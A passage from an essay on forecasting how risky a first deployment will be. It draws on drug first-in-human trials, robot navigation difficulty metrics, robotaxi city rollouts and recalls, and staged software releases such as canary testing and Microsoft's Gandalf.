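Dose-finding is difficult partly because drugs leave the body at different speeds in different species. Developers often predict the speed in humans by fitting a line to data from a few animals of different weights. *Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva et al., 2026) gives an invented example with four species. The line fits the animal data well, with an R² of 0.94, and predicts that humans will clear the drug from 110 ml of blood a minute. But the 95% prediction interval runs from 6 to 1,970 ml. At the lower end, a person would be exposed to about 18 times as much drug as expected, which is more than the usual tenfold safety factor allows for.

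This explains only some failures. Better estimates of clearance wouldn't have protected the TGN1412 volunteers, whose cells reacted to the antibody differently from those of the test animals. And disasters in phase I are rare despite this uncertainty. Before the Rennes trial, a presentation by the US drug regulator, the FDA, described phase I trials as having a long history of safety, with TGN1412 as the "one glaring failure".

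### The European rules

The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first trials in humans in 2007 and revised it in July 2017, after the death and injuries in Rennes exposed gaps in it. Three of the guideline's precautions are most relevant here.

The first dose should take account of both the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in people and the largest dose that was safe in animals. In *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*, researchers calculated a starting dose of 4.9 billionths of a gram per kilogram from tests on cells and 3.2 from animal data with a tenfold safety factor, so they chose 3.

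In *sentinel dosing*, one or two people receive each new dose before the rest of their group, and dose-finding trials should follow this practice. The Expert Scientific Group recommended starting with one person and waiting long enough for a reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. Researchers should also decide before the trial which results will make them stop. In Rennes, the other five volunteers took another dose the morning after the first volunteer went to hospital.

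The Royal Statistical Society wanted developers to go further and estimate in advance the number of adverse reactions at each dose. It also proposed that developers and regulators independently rate each planned dose as low, medium or high risk, and that healthy volunteers never receive a high-risk dose. These estimates and ratings would amount to a forecast of difficulty that people could later check against the results.

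All these precautions depend on assumptions about the drug. A low starting dose protects the first volunteers, but as Sims points out, later doses must eventually reach the range where the drug has an effect. If the response rises steeply there, one ordinary step can be too large. Sentinel dosing and stopping rules assume that harm appears before the next person takes the drug:

| Drug | When harm appeared | Would a one-day wait after the first volunteer have helped? |
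|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 | 1–2 hours after one infusion | Yes, it would probably have spared five people |
| BIA 10-2474 | Fifth day of daily doses | No |
| Fialuridine | 13th week of daily doses | No |

Researchers could wait longer, but a trial with five dose levels and a 13-week wait at each would take 15 months and would still miss harm that appeared in the 14th week. The right wait depends on how quickly the drug does harm, which is one of the things researchers run the trial to find out. A hospital that runs one robot for a day before switching on the others similarly assumes that any harm will appear within a day.

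### Harms found after approval

Even the large trials run before approval miss some dangers. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. Other dangers appear only after years of use, or in patients whom the trials excluded.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had at least one serious safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 new or strengthened boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications from the regulator. For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Many of these drugs remained useful, because a warning can tell doctors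 which patients to monitor or which combinations to avoid.

Some characteristics known at approval were associated with a higher risk of later safety events. These events were about twice as frequent for biological drugs and for those with accelerated approval, and nearly four times as frequent for psychiatric drugs. A regulator could use such figures to decide which drugs to monitor most closely, but not to predict what would go wrong with any of them.

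## Predicting where robots and driverless cars will fail

Engineers can examine a building before sending a robot into it. Researchers have used corridor measurements, photographs of wards and simulations to forecast how well a robot will do. Most of these forecasts are for a robot that has already finished learning, so a bad score means that one particular policy will do badly in the building, which doesn't always mean that the building is hard to learn.

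### Difficulty read off a map

Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, tried to predict how hard a space is to cross from its floor plan. They generated 300 obstacle courses on a grid, widened every obstacle to allow for the size of the robot, and planned a path through the remaining free space. They then calculated five numbers for each path:

- *Distance to the closest obstacle*, averaged along the path.
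- *Average visibility*, the distance to an obstacle averaged over eight directions.
- *Dispersion*, the number of times the view switches between open and blocked in a full turn. More switches mean more possible ways out, and so more chances for the robot to pick a bad one.
- *Characteristic dimension*, the free space along the tightest line through a point. A long tunnel has good average visibility but a small characteristic dimension.
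- *Tortuosity*, the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance. A six-metre path between points five metres apart scores 1.2.

To find out how much each number matters, they ran a simulated robot through every course ten times, five with each of two common planning programs, for a total of 3,000 runs. They defined a course's difficulty as the average crossing time per metre, with a 30-second penalty whenever the robot failed to reach the end. They then trained a small neural network to predict this difficulty from the five numbers. Its typical error was about 0.1 seconds per metre, compared with an average crossing time of about 3.3 seconds per metre.

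To test the network's predictions, the researchers built five new courses out of cardboard boxes and ran a physical robot through each one ten times. The line they fitted to the results had a slope of 0.96, so for each extra second per metre that the network predicted, the robot took about 0.96 seconds per metre longer. Five courses is a small sample, and the slope doesn't show how far individual courses lie from the line, but this is still a good result for a forecast that needs only a map.

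The slope was 1.17 for one planning program and 0.74 for the other, so the same boxes were harder for one robot than for another with identical wheels and sensors. The combined score doesn't show this difference because it averages the two.

The score also mixes slowness with failure, though the difference would matter to a hospital. On a five-metre course, getting stuck once in ten runs adds about 0.6 seconds per metre, the same as driving a little more slowly on every run.

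### Obstacles that move

A floor plan doesn't show the people moving through a space. In *Evaluating Dynamic Environment Difficulty for Obstacle Avoidance Benchmarking*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used more than 1.5 million simulated trials to compare six measures of difficulty for spaces with moving obstacles. *Survivability* was the best measure. It is the average time, over many points in the space, that a robot could stand still before something hit it, with each time capped at a maximum. For example, if an obstacle hits one point after two seconds and nothing hits a second point before the three-second maximum, the survivability is 2.5 seconds.

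Survivability had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the success rates of the planning programs. Obstacle density, the share of the floor that obstacles cover, had a correlation of only 0.50, mainly because it doesn't account for speed. Among maps where all the obstacles moved equally fast, its correlation rose to between 0.76 and 0.79. According to the researchers' fitted formula, increasing the obstacles' speed from four to six metres per second raises a map's difficulty about as much as adding ten obstacles.

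This measure fits unusually well with the second premise, that measuring costs less and does less harm than learning. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has to put a robot among the obstacles. A hospital could record people's movements in a corridor for a week, replay the recording and calculate how long an imaginary robot would last at each point.

Real people react to robots by stepping aside, stopping to look or walking behind one to see where it is going, but a recording made without a robot contains none of these reactions. The simulator also removed all errors in perception and control, so the correlation of 0.93 was measured for robots that locate every obstacle in view perfectly and move exactly as planned.

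### What a sensor rules out

Robots with poor sensors may be unable to work safely however much they learn. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calculates an upper limit on how successful any policy using a given sensor can be.

For a task with a single decision, the limit depends on two numbers. One is q, the best success rate a robot could achieve without looking at anything. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor's reading and the true situation, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. One version of their theorem says that no policy can have a success rate above the largest p for which

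p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

The left side measures how far a success rate of p is from the success rate of blind guessing. The inequality therefore means that a robot can't improve on guessing by more than its sensor's information allows.

If the robot's camera in the two-switch plant room reads the worn labels correctly 80% of the time, it provides 0.193 units of information (I). Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so q is 0.5. The largest p that satisfies the inequality is then 0.8, which is the success rate of a robot that always acts on the camera's reading. If the camera revealed nothing, I would be zero and the limit would be 0.5.

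In harder tasks, nobody can work out the best policy, but it may still be possible to calculate q and I. In one of the paper's examples, a robot faces six round obstacles in random positions and has to choose one of ten fixed paths. Its noisy depth sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along several rays, and each ray has a 5% chance of missing an obstacle. With five rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. With 50 rays, a trained neural network avoided collisions about 86% of the time. A developer with the five-ray sensor could therefore buy a better sensor instead of continuing to look for better software.

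Engineers can calculate this limit before deployment because the calculation doesn't involve a policy. It needs only the likely positions of the obstacles, the sensor's error rates and a list of which paths hit which obstacles. Majumdar and colleagues sampled 20,000 random layouts on a computer to estimate what a blind robot could achieve. If a hospital permitted collisions on at most 10% of runs, the limit of 79% would rule out the five-ray robot without a real trial. Gangrade and colleagues' test would cause collisions before reaching the same answer, because it has to try actions to find out whether a safe one exists.

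The limit also depends on the task. In another of the paper's examples, a robot has to reach a goal without falling into lava, but doesn't know where it starts. If it goes left once and then right twice, it reaches the goal from any starting point. With a sensor that reveals nothing, the robot averages 3.425 points by following this plan, and the calculated limit is 3.5. An almost blind robot can do well in a building where one fixed routine always works.

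However, the limit depends on an accurate description of the sensor. If the developer's error rates leave out glass doors, the real robot could do worse than the calculation allows, and the paper leaves inaccurate sensor models to future work. The calculation for longer tasks also has to go through every possible sequence of actions. With ten actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps.

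A low limit is much more informative than a high one. A limit of 99% would not mean that any learner could reach 99%, or could do so without hundreds of collisions.

### Editing photographs to find failures

A robot that works well in one room may fail in another for reasons its makers wouldn't guess. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up objects using more than 3,000 demonstrations, and it succeeded about 65% of the time. Changing the table's height cut its success rate to about 10%, but having a person stand close to the table made almost no difference.

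Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. The researchers' method, RoboART, does this with edited photographs instead of real trials:

1. Take photographs from the robot's cameras under normal conditions.
2. Ask an image-editing model to change one thing, such as the colour of the light, and discard edits that don't match the instruction.
3. Feed each edited photograph to the robot's policy, and measure how far the policy's internal representation of it is from those of the most similar normal photographs.
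4. Flag the photograph as unusual if the distance is above a threshold. Set the threshold so that the share of normal photographs it flags equals the robot's normal failure rate, here 35%.
5. Predict that the robot will fail as often as the method flags the edited photographs.

If the method flags 90 of 100 photographs with a raised table, for example, it predicts a success rate of 10%.

The researchers tested two policies under twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a nearby person and a different table height. They ran at least 20 real trials of each policy in each condition, for more than 500 in all. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and real results were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively.

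The paper describes an error of 19 points as roughly what noise would produce with about 20 trials per condition. This seems generous, because with 20 trials and a true success rate near 50%, noise alone would produce an average error of about 9 points. The 10-point error is therefore about as low as the test could show, but the 19-point error probably includes real mistakes in the predictions. Even so, the predictions are accurate enough for a developer to choose which conditions to test first.

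RoboART can't detect anything that doesn't appear in a photograph. If someone fills an empty box with books, the photograph stays the same, but the robot may drop the box. The edits can also be unrealistic. For instance, changing the colour of the light doesn't change the shadows. People still choose which conditions to try, so if nobody at a hospital thinks of wet floors, the hospital won't get a prediction for them.

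### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and real trials are unbiased but expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two to estimate how well a robot does in reality. They run many simulated trials, repeat a random few of them with a real robot, and calculate

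estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

where the second average covers only the trials they ran both ways. Suppose the average score in 2,000 simulated trials is 0.78. In 60 of these trials, which the researchers repeat in reality, the simulated average is 0.80 and the real average is 0.65. The simulator is 0.15 too optimistic, so the estimate is 0.63.

The simulator can be wrong on average without spoiling the result, since the second term corrects for that, but it has to be wrong by a similar amount each time. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, their difference varies less than the real scores do only when the correlation between real and simulated scores is above 0.5. Below that, the hospital would do better to ignore the simulator.

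Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They paired 60 real tests with simulations, added hundreds or thousands of simulated tests on other objects, and compared the resulting confidence interval with one from real tests alone:

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | More than 25% |
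| General-purpose model, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| Same model, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only because the researchers removed one starting position, which was hard both in reality and in simulation. The simulation results separated the hard position from the easy ones but didn't predict the smaller differences that remained. A simulator that reliably separates very hard wards from easy ones might therefore be no help in choosing between two ordinary wards.

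Extra simulations also stop helping quite soon. With the general-purpose model, the confidence interval stopped shrinking by about 5,000 simulated trials, even when the number was raised to 50,000, because the 60 real trials limit how precisely the simulator's bias can be measured. For the policy with the best correlation, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still too wide to estimate the rate of an injury that happens once in 1,000 trips.

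The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated tests are random samples from the same set of situations. In this experiment, the extra simulated objects came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real objects. The same assumption would be much riskier for a hospital that simulated its wards using another hospital's floor plans.

### How hard the failures are to learn

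These methods estimate how well a policy will do, not how much work it would take to improve it, and a policy that does very badly can sometimes be improved with little new data. In the study with edited photographs, Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART rated worst for one policy, and retrained it. The policy had done very badly in these conditions, but retraining raised its success rate there to between two and seven times its former level. Its success rate also rose to between two and five times its former level under colours of light and table that the new demonstrations didn't include.

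*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring the harm of learning. It describes a robot that learns which routes through a new building it can't travel safely. The robot first learns, in other buildings, what kinds of image lead to errors in its depth estimates, and which of those errors lead to failures. In a new building, it can then avoid a blank wall or a reflective surface that it has never hit. If it only counted failures on each route, it would have to fail on a route before it could avoid that route.

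They compared this robot with one that only counted its failures. Catastrophic failures were those that ended the task for good, such as collisions:

| Setting | Tasks | Catastrophic failures when only counting | Catastrophic failures when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole floor of a building | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 6 | 1 |

On the same floor, one learner had four catastrophic failures and the other had none, so prior knowledge again matters as much as the building. These numbers measure the harm a robot does while learning a new place, which is what a hospital wants to know. But the researchers obtained them by letting the robots fail, rather than by predicting them from the floor plan.

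The predictions were right more than 70% of the time, and most of the errors involved hazards that looked very different from those in the training buildings. The robot can also become overconfident because it combines predictions from successive trips as if each were independent evidence, even though a second picture of the same shiny floor adds hardly any information. If it initially estimates a 1% chance that a route will cause a failure, and the camera-based prediction is 70% on each of two trips, the combined estimate is 99.8%.

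### How driverless taxis enter a new city

Waymo faces the same problem every time it expands. According to Waymo's *Servus München* (2026), people will first drive its cars in Munich while the company maps the streets in detail. Trained specialists will then sit behind the wheel while the software drives. The company hopes to open the service to the public towards the end of 2027, more than a year after the first cars arrive.

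The later steps are also gradual. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported in July that Waymo was about to remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that the company was gradually admitting the public in San Diego, Tampa and Denver, which brought the service to 14 cities. By 14 October, anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could order a ride, according to Waymo's announcement *From the road* (2026).

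Before each software release, Waymo checks it against approval guidelines and prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is reasonable. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), which was written outside the company, describes this process. Waymo lists the hazards, sets acceptance criteria such as avoiding incidents and obeying traffic rules, and keeps looking for new hazards after release. One of its standards for collision avoidance is a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger.

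This procedure approves software, and its public descriptions don't include a difficulty score for each city. Waymo checks that the procedure works using crash data from cities where it already operates, and argues that this builds confidence in similar results elsewhere. This track-record argument has the same weakness as the one from pilots, because the next city may be unlike the earlier ones.

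Outsiders know even less about Waymo's competitors. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates or compare them between cities.

### Crash rates by city

Waymo's figures through June 2026 include crashes in which anyone was injured, however slightly:

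| City | Million driverless miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Human crash rates, a measure of a city's difficulty that anyone can look up before deploying a car, predict Waymo's crash rates poorly. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many, though chance could put the true ratio anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.8. Los Angeles is the second-safest of the five cities for human drivers but has the highest rate for Waymo. Some of the difference may come from the human figures, because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes with a single national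 estimate, and the share of crashes that people report may vary by city.

The ranking also changes with the type of crash, and San Francisco can look like either an easy or a hard city for Waymo's cars depending on the analysis. IIHS counted all crashes serious enough that a person would probably report them to the police, using data only up to 2024. It found Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. But in Waymo's count of injuries, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five cities. Waymo also adjusts its figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

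These rates measure how well Waymo's software drives in a city after the company has prepared for it. They leave out how much work that preparation took, so they can't show how hard the city was to learn. They also cover only five of the 14 cities where the service was running by September.

### Harm without a crash

A car can do harm without hitting anything. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Construction sites limit what a careful survey can achieve, because even a detailed map goes out of date whenever a road closes.

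Stopping can be dangerous too. Driverless cars usually stop when they can't continue safely, and *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reconsiders this rule. It cites press reports about Waymo's cars in a San Francisco power cut, and about one that blocked an ambulance crew on the way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Many methods for safe learning rely on a fallback policy that is always safe. Stopping is a good fallback on most streets, but not when the car blocks an ambulance. A power cut can also make many cars stop at once, and a trial with two cars would hardly reveal that problem.

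### The school-bus recall

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions…*.

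Waymo finished updating the software on the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). A year later, NHTSA opened a new query into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

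The update clearly didn't end the problem, but this doesn't prove that it did nothing. NHTSA has not published the total number of violations, and knowing that a majority came after the update doesn't tell us whether the rate changed. Waymo's driverless mileage in Austin stood at 10.7 million at the end of 2025 and had almost doubled by June 2026, so even an unchanged rate would have put many violations after the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, although a car can pass a bus without being cited. The query is not a finding of fault.

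Waiting for this danger to appear on the road would have been a poor way for Waymo to measure it before entering Austin. The 19 recorded violations amount to roughly one or two per million miles, so a supervised test of 100,000 miles would have had more than an 80% chance of including none. But the law on school buses is public, and engineers can stage the situation with a borrowed bus. Staged tests could cover many arrangements of the bus, its lights and the children, though probably not every one that occurs on real streets.

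Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…*. The violations therefore don't appear in the crash rates, where Austin and Atlanta look like two of Waymo's best cities. Waymo's cars had about 11 injury crashes in Austin through June 2026, fewer than the number of violations Austin's schools recorded. The public record does contain some evidence of how hard this one rule was to learn. The cars broke it at least 25 times in two cities, Waymo updated about 3,000 cars, and a year later the regulator still didn't know whether they had learned it.

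## Staged software releases as measurements

Waymo admits a few riders in a new city before it admits everyone. Large software companies release updates in similar stages many times a day, often to millions of users, so their experience shows how much a company can learn from a small stage before a fault reaches everyone.

### How a canary release works

The first small stage of a software release is called a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's engineering guidance, describes the process roughly as follows:

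1. Send a small share of the traffic to the new version, the canary. The rest stays on the old version, which serves as the control group.
2. Choose a few metrics that reflect trouble for users, such as failed requests and slow responses.
3. Wait until the canary has handled a representative mix of requests, preferably including a busy period.
4. Compare the two groups over the same period.
5. If the canary is clearly worse, go back to the old version. Otherwise, give the new version a larger share and repeat.

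In Google's example, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The failure rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which engineers might mistake for ordinary trouble. The fault is obvious when they count failures separately for each version.

The control group matters because traffic changes constantly. If engineers replaced the whole service on a Monday and compared it with the day before, they would be comparing a working day with a weekend. Google advises against using more than about a dozen metrics, because noisy metrics cause false alarms, and people then start to ignore the results.

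Canary releases are now routine at many companies. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen report that their company, CloudKitchens, uses them for over 80% of its service releases. They expect such checks to become more important as AI writes more code. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

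### Microsoft's Gandalf

Comparing two versions is harder when hundreds of other changes are under way. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had more than 300 rollouts a day when Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, described the system that monitored them. An Azure update went through three test environments, called stage, canary and pilot, and then through production regions, starting with those that had little traffic. Gandalf watched for faults and decided which update, if any, to blame:

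1. It forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, using the past 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
2. Each fault counts as a vote against every component updated on that machine shortly before it. Recent updates get more weight. If the same fault was already occurring before an update, that counts in the update's favour.
3. It drops a suspect unless the update accounts for at least 80% of the machines with the fault.
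4. A classifier trained on past cases decides whether the damage is wide enough to stop the rollout.

In eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' software. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time, and no bad update caused a major outage. It blocked 99.2% of the suspicious updates before they reached production.

For updates to the services that manage those machines, Li and colleagues' counts show that Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real problems, or 95%. It raised 39 alarms, 2 of which were false, and missed 2 real problems. The paper reports a higher figure, 99.8%, which seems to come from dividing the two misses by all 1,200 or so rollouts, most of which had no problems.

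People can also overrule a correct alarm. In one case, Gandalf stopped an update in the canary stage because another team's component had begun to fail. The team behind the update thought the failures were unrelated and went ahead. Gandalf raised the same alarm in the pilot stage, and the team investigated and found that its update had caused the failures.

### How long a rare fault takes to appear

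Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them, or 10,000 an hour, to a new version, called the canary. If the new version has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests, the canary fails once every ten hours on average. By the rule of three, it must handle 300,000 requests, which takes 30 hours, to have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

| Share of traffic | Time for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | Further failures if going back takes an hour |
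|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 hours | 0.1 |
| 10% | 3 hours | 1 |
| 100% | 18 minutes | 10 |

The 300,000 requests include three failures on average, whatever the size of the stage, so discovering a fault does as much harm in a small stage as in a large one. A smaller stage reduces only the harm done afterward, while people work out what is wrong and restore the old version.

That saving is largest for obvious faults. If 20% of requests fail, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the canary's first 14 requests will fail, and those arrive in about five seconds. If rolling back then takes an hour, 2,000 requests fail in that hour with a 1% stage, compared with 200,000 with a full release.

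A few failed web requests hardly matter, but if each failure injured someone, a staged release could not reveal the fault without at least one injury, however small the stage. Robots also collect evidence far more slowly than web services. At the rate of the busier hospital in the Moscow pilot, 300,000 deliveries would take about 28 years, even if every robot ran the new version.

The wait is much longer if the old version sometimes fails too. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 requests for unrelated reasons. The new fault then raises the failure rate by only a tenth, and the canary needs about 4.4 million requests before the difference equals two standard errors. At 10,000 requests an hour, that takes 18 days, so a company that releases a new version every week would replace this one before detecting the fault.

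### Checking continuously

An engineer who doesn't want to wait 18 days for results might apply an ordinary 5% significance test repeatedly as data accumulate, but this will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and about 32% with 50, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

A *sequential test* allows continuous checking without this problem. Suppose the canary gets 1% of the traffic. If it is no worse than the control group, each failure has a 1% chance of coming from the canary. If the canary fails twice as often, the chance is about 2%. The test's score starts at 1. Each canary failure multiplies it by 1.98, and each control failure multiplies it by 0.9901.

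If the canary is no worse, a failure leaves the score unchanged on average:

0.01 × 1.98 + 0.99 × 0.9901 = 1.

The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler can't have more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, because the average amount they hold would then exceed one dollar. So if engineers stop the release when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often they check the score. Castellano and colleagues' method for discarding unsafe machines uses the same principle.

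If the canary fails twice as often, the score takes about 800 failures to reach 20, or about eight hours at 100 failures an hour across the whole service. Detecting the fault that raises the failure rate by a tenth takes about 26 days on average, even with a test designed for an increase of that size. A busy evening doesn't cause a false alarm, because it increases failures in both groups.

The 5% limit also applies to only one metric. Gandalf monitored more than 2,000 types of fault, so checking them all hourly would mean at least 48,000 checks a day. At the 5% level, about 2,400 of these would be false alarms. Gandalf's threshold of four standard deviations would reduce that to about three a day if fault counts followed a normal distribution.

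### Faults that small stages miss

This arithmetic assumes that every request is equally likely to trigger the fault. But many faults occur only under particular conditions, and a canary can't reveal them if those conditions don't arise during the stage.

Some conditions exist in only a few places. Li and colleagues describe an update that passed all its earlier stages and failed in one region of France, where it exposed a compatibility bug in another component. Gandalf stopped the rollout after the bug affected three customer subscriptions. A hospital could have the same problem if only one ward had glass doors.

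Other faults develop slowly. One Azure network update caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after installation, because the script that upgraded the hardware's built-in software had missed one model. Another update deleted an important folder, which did no harm until a later update tried to use it. Gandalf then attributed the failure to the later update. Most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour, but no wait, however long, would have caught them all.

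Faults that depend on total load are the hardest to find at a small scale. Suppose a hospital lift can make 60 trips an hour. People use it 30 times an hour, and each of six robots uses it 2.5 times, for a total of 45. By the standard formula for a simple queue, the average time to wait and ride is

1/(60 − 45) hours = 4 minutes.

Suppose a new version of the software makes a robot use the lift twice as often. If one robot gets the new version, the total rises to 47.5 trips and the average time to 4.8 minutes. The other five robots wait for the same lift and are delayed just as much, so comparing the canary with the control group shows no difference in waiting time.

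Google warns about this kind of interference and recommends checking absolute performance as well. The hospital would then notice that the lift had become 0.8 minutes slower. With six robots, demand would reach 60 trips an hour and the queue would grow without limit, so an estimate of 4.8 minutes, six times the first delay, would be too low.

Cloud services can fail in a similar way. On 20 October 2026, a London data centre lost power and its emergency generators didn't start. According to Google Cloud (2026), its workload moved to neighbouring data centres, which lacked the capacity to handle it, and errors spread across the region. Google had designed its regional services to survive the loss of one such data centre.

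### Changes that skip the stages

Several of the best-known recent outages happened at companies that released software in stages but sent other changes to everyone at once.

CrowdStrike makes security software for Windows computers and updates it with files of new detection rules. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. The rules in the company's tests and in several earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value and did not crash. The new file contained the first rule that checked that field, and the software crashed when it tried to read the value.

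CrowdStrike hadn't released the file in stages. Even a 1% stage would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because affected computers crashed as soon as Windows sent the next message of the relevant kind. The company now releases new rules to successively larger groups, waits after each step, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

Google's staged release of a new feature did not reveal the fault that caused its June 2025 outage. According to the company's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google released the feature region by region, starting on 29 May. Only a certain kind of policy change could trigger the fault, and none occurred during the rollout. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) calls this rollout "staging land mines across regions". On 12 June, someone added a policy with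 blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program that checks requests crashed in every region.

The new version handled ordinary requests for two weeks without ever running the faulty code. The rollout therefore included no trials of that code, although total exposure made it look like a very large trial. Google promised to copy global data gradually in future and to put new features behind switches that engineers can turn on one region at a time.

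A staged change made an outage harder to understand at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, the company was gradually changing permissions in a database. Every five minutes, a query to the database produced a file for the machine-learning system that detects bots. If the query ran on a part of the database that had already changed, the file was too large and crashed the software that read it. Each new file went to the whole network, so the network kept failing and recovering as bad and good files alternated (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally again about three hours after the failures began.

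On 5 December, a change to a security tool took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company was rushing to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Bot detection also needs frequent updates, because attackers keep changing their methods. The best argument against staging such changes is that every hour of waiting leaves some customers unprotected.

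Cloudflare (2026) concluded that it rarely needs to change the whole network instantly. It already released software in stages, first to employees and then to growing shares of customers. By May 2026, it had extended this method to most internal configuration changes, which now reverse automatically if something goes wrong. If a file is unreadable, the software now keeps using the last good one.

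The bot-detection file is especially relevant to machines that keep learning after release. A hospital might test a robot's software carefully in one ward and then let every robot download a newly learned policy each night, in which case the staged release would cover the program but miss changes in the robots' behaviour.

Some outages have nothing to do with releases. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. It includes a Microsoft outage in November that affected hundreds of thousands of users or more. *Microsoft’s Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) reports that part of Microsoft's cloud on the US west coast failed for five hours in July after someone accidentally removed network routes.

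### How many stages learning takes

A canary release normally tests one finished version on more and more users. A learner also needs stages so that it can use what it learned in one to decide what to try in the next. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask how many separate deployments this takes, a number they call *deployment complexity*.

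In this model, the learner chooses a policy, runs it N times without changing it, studies the data and then chooses the next policy. After K deployments, it must return a policy within ε of the best. N can be large, but it may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Otherwise, the learner could try everything at random in one enormous deployment.

Suppose a robot has to pass through 100 rooms. In each room, only one of ten actions leads to the next room, and any other action ends the run. A robot that acts at random passes six rooms about once in a million runs. Each deployment of a million runs therefore reveals the way through about six more rooms, so the robot needs about 17 deployments to learn the whole route. With a million times as many runs in each deployment, it would learn about 12 rooms per deployment and still need eight or nine deployments.

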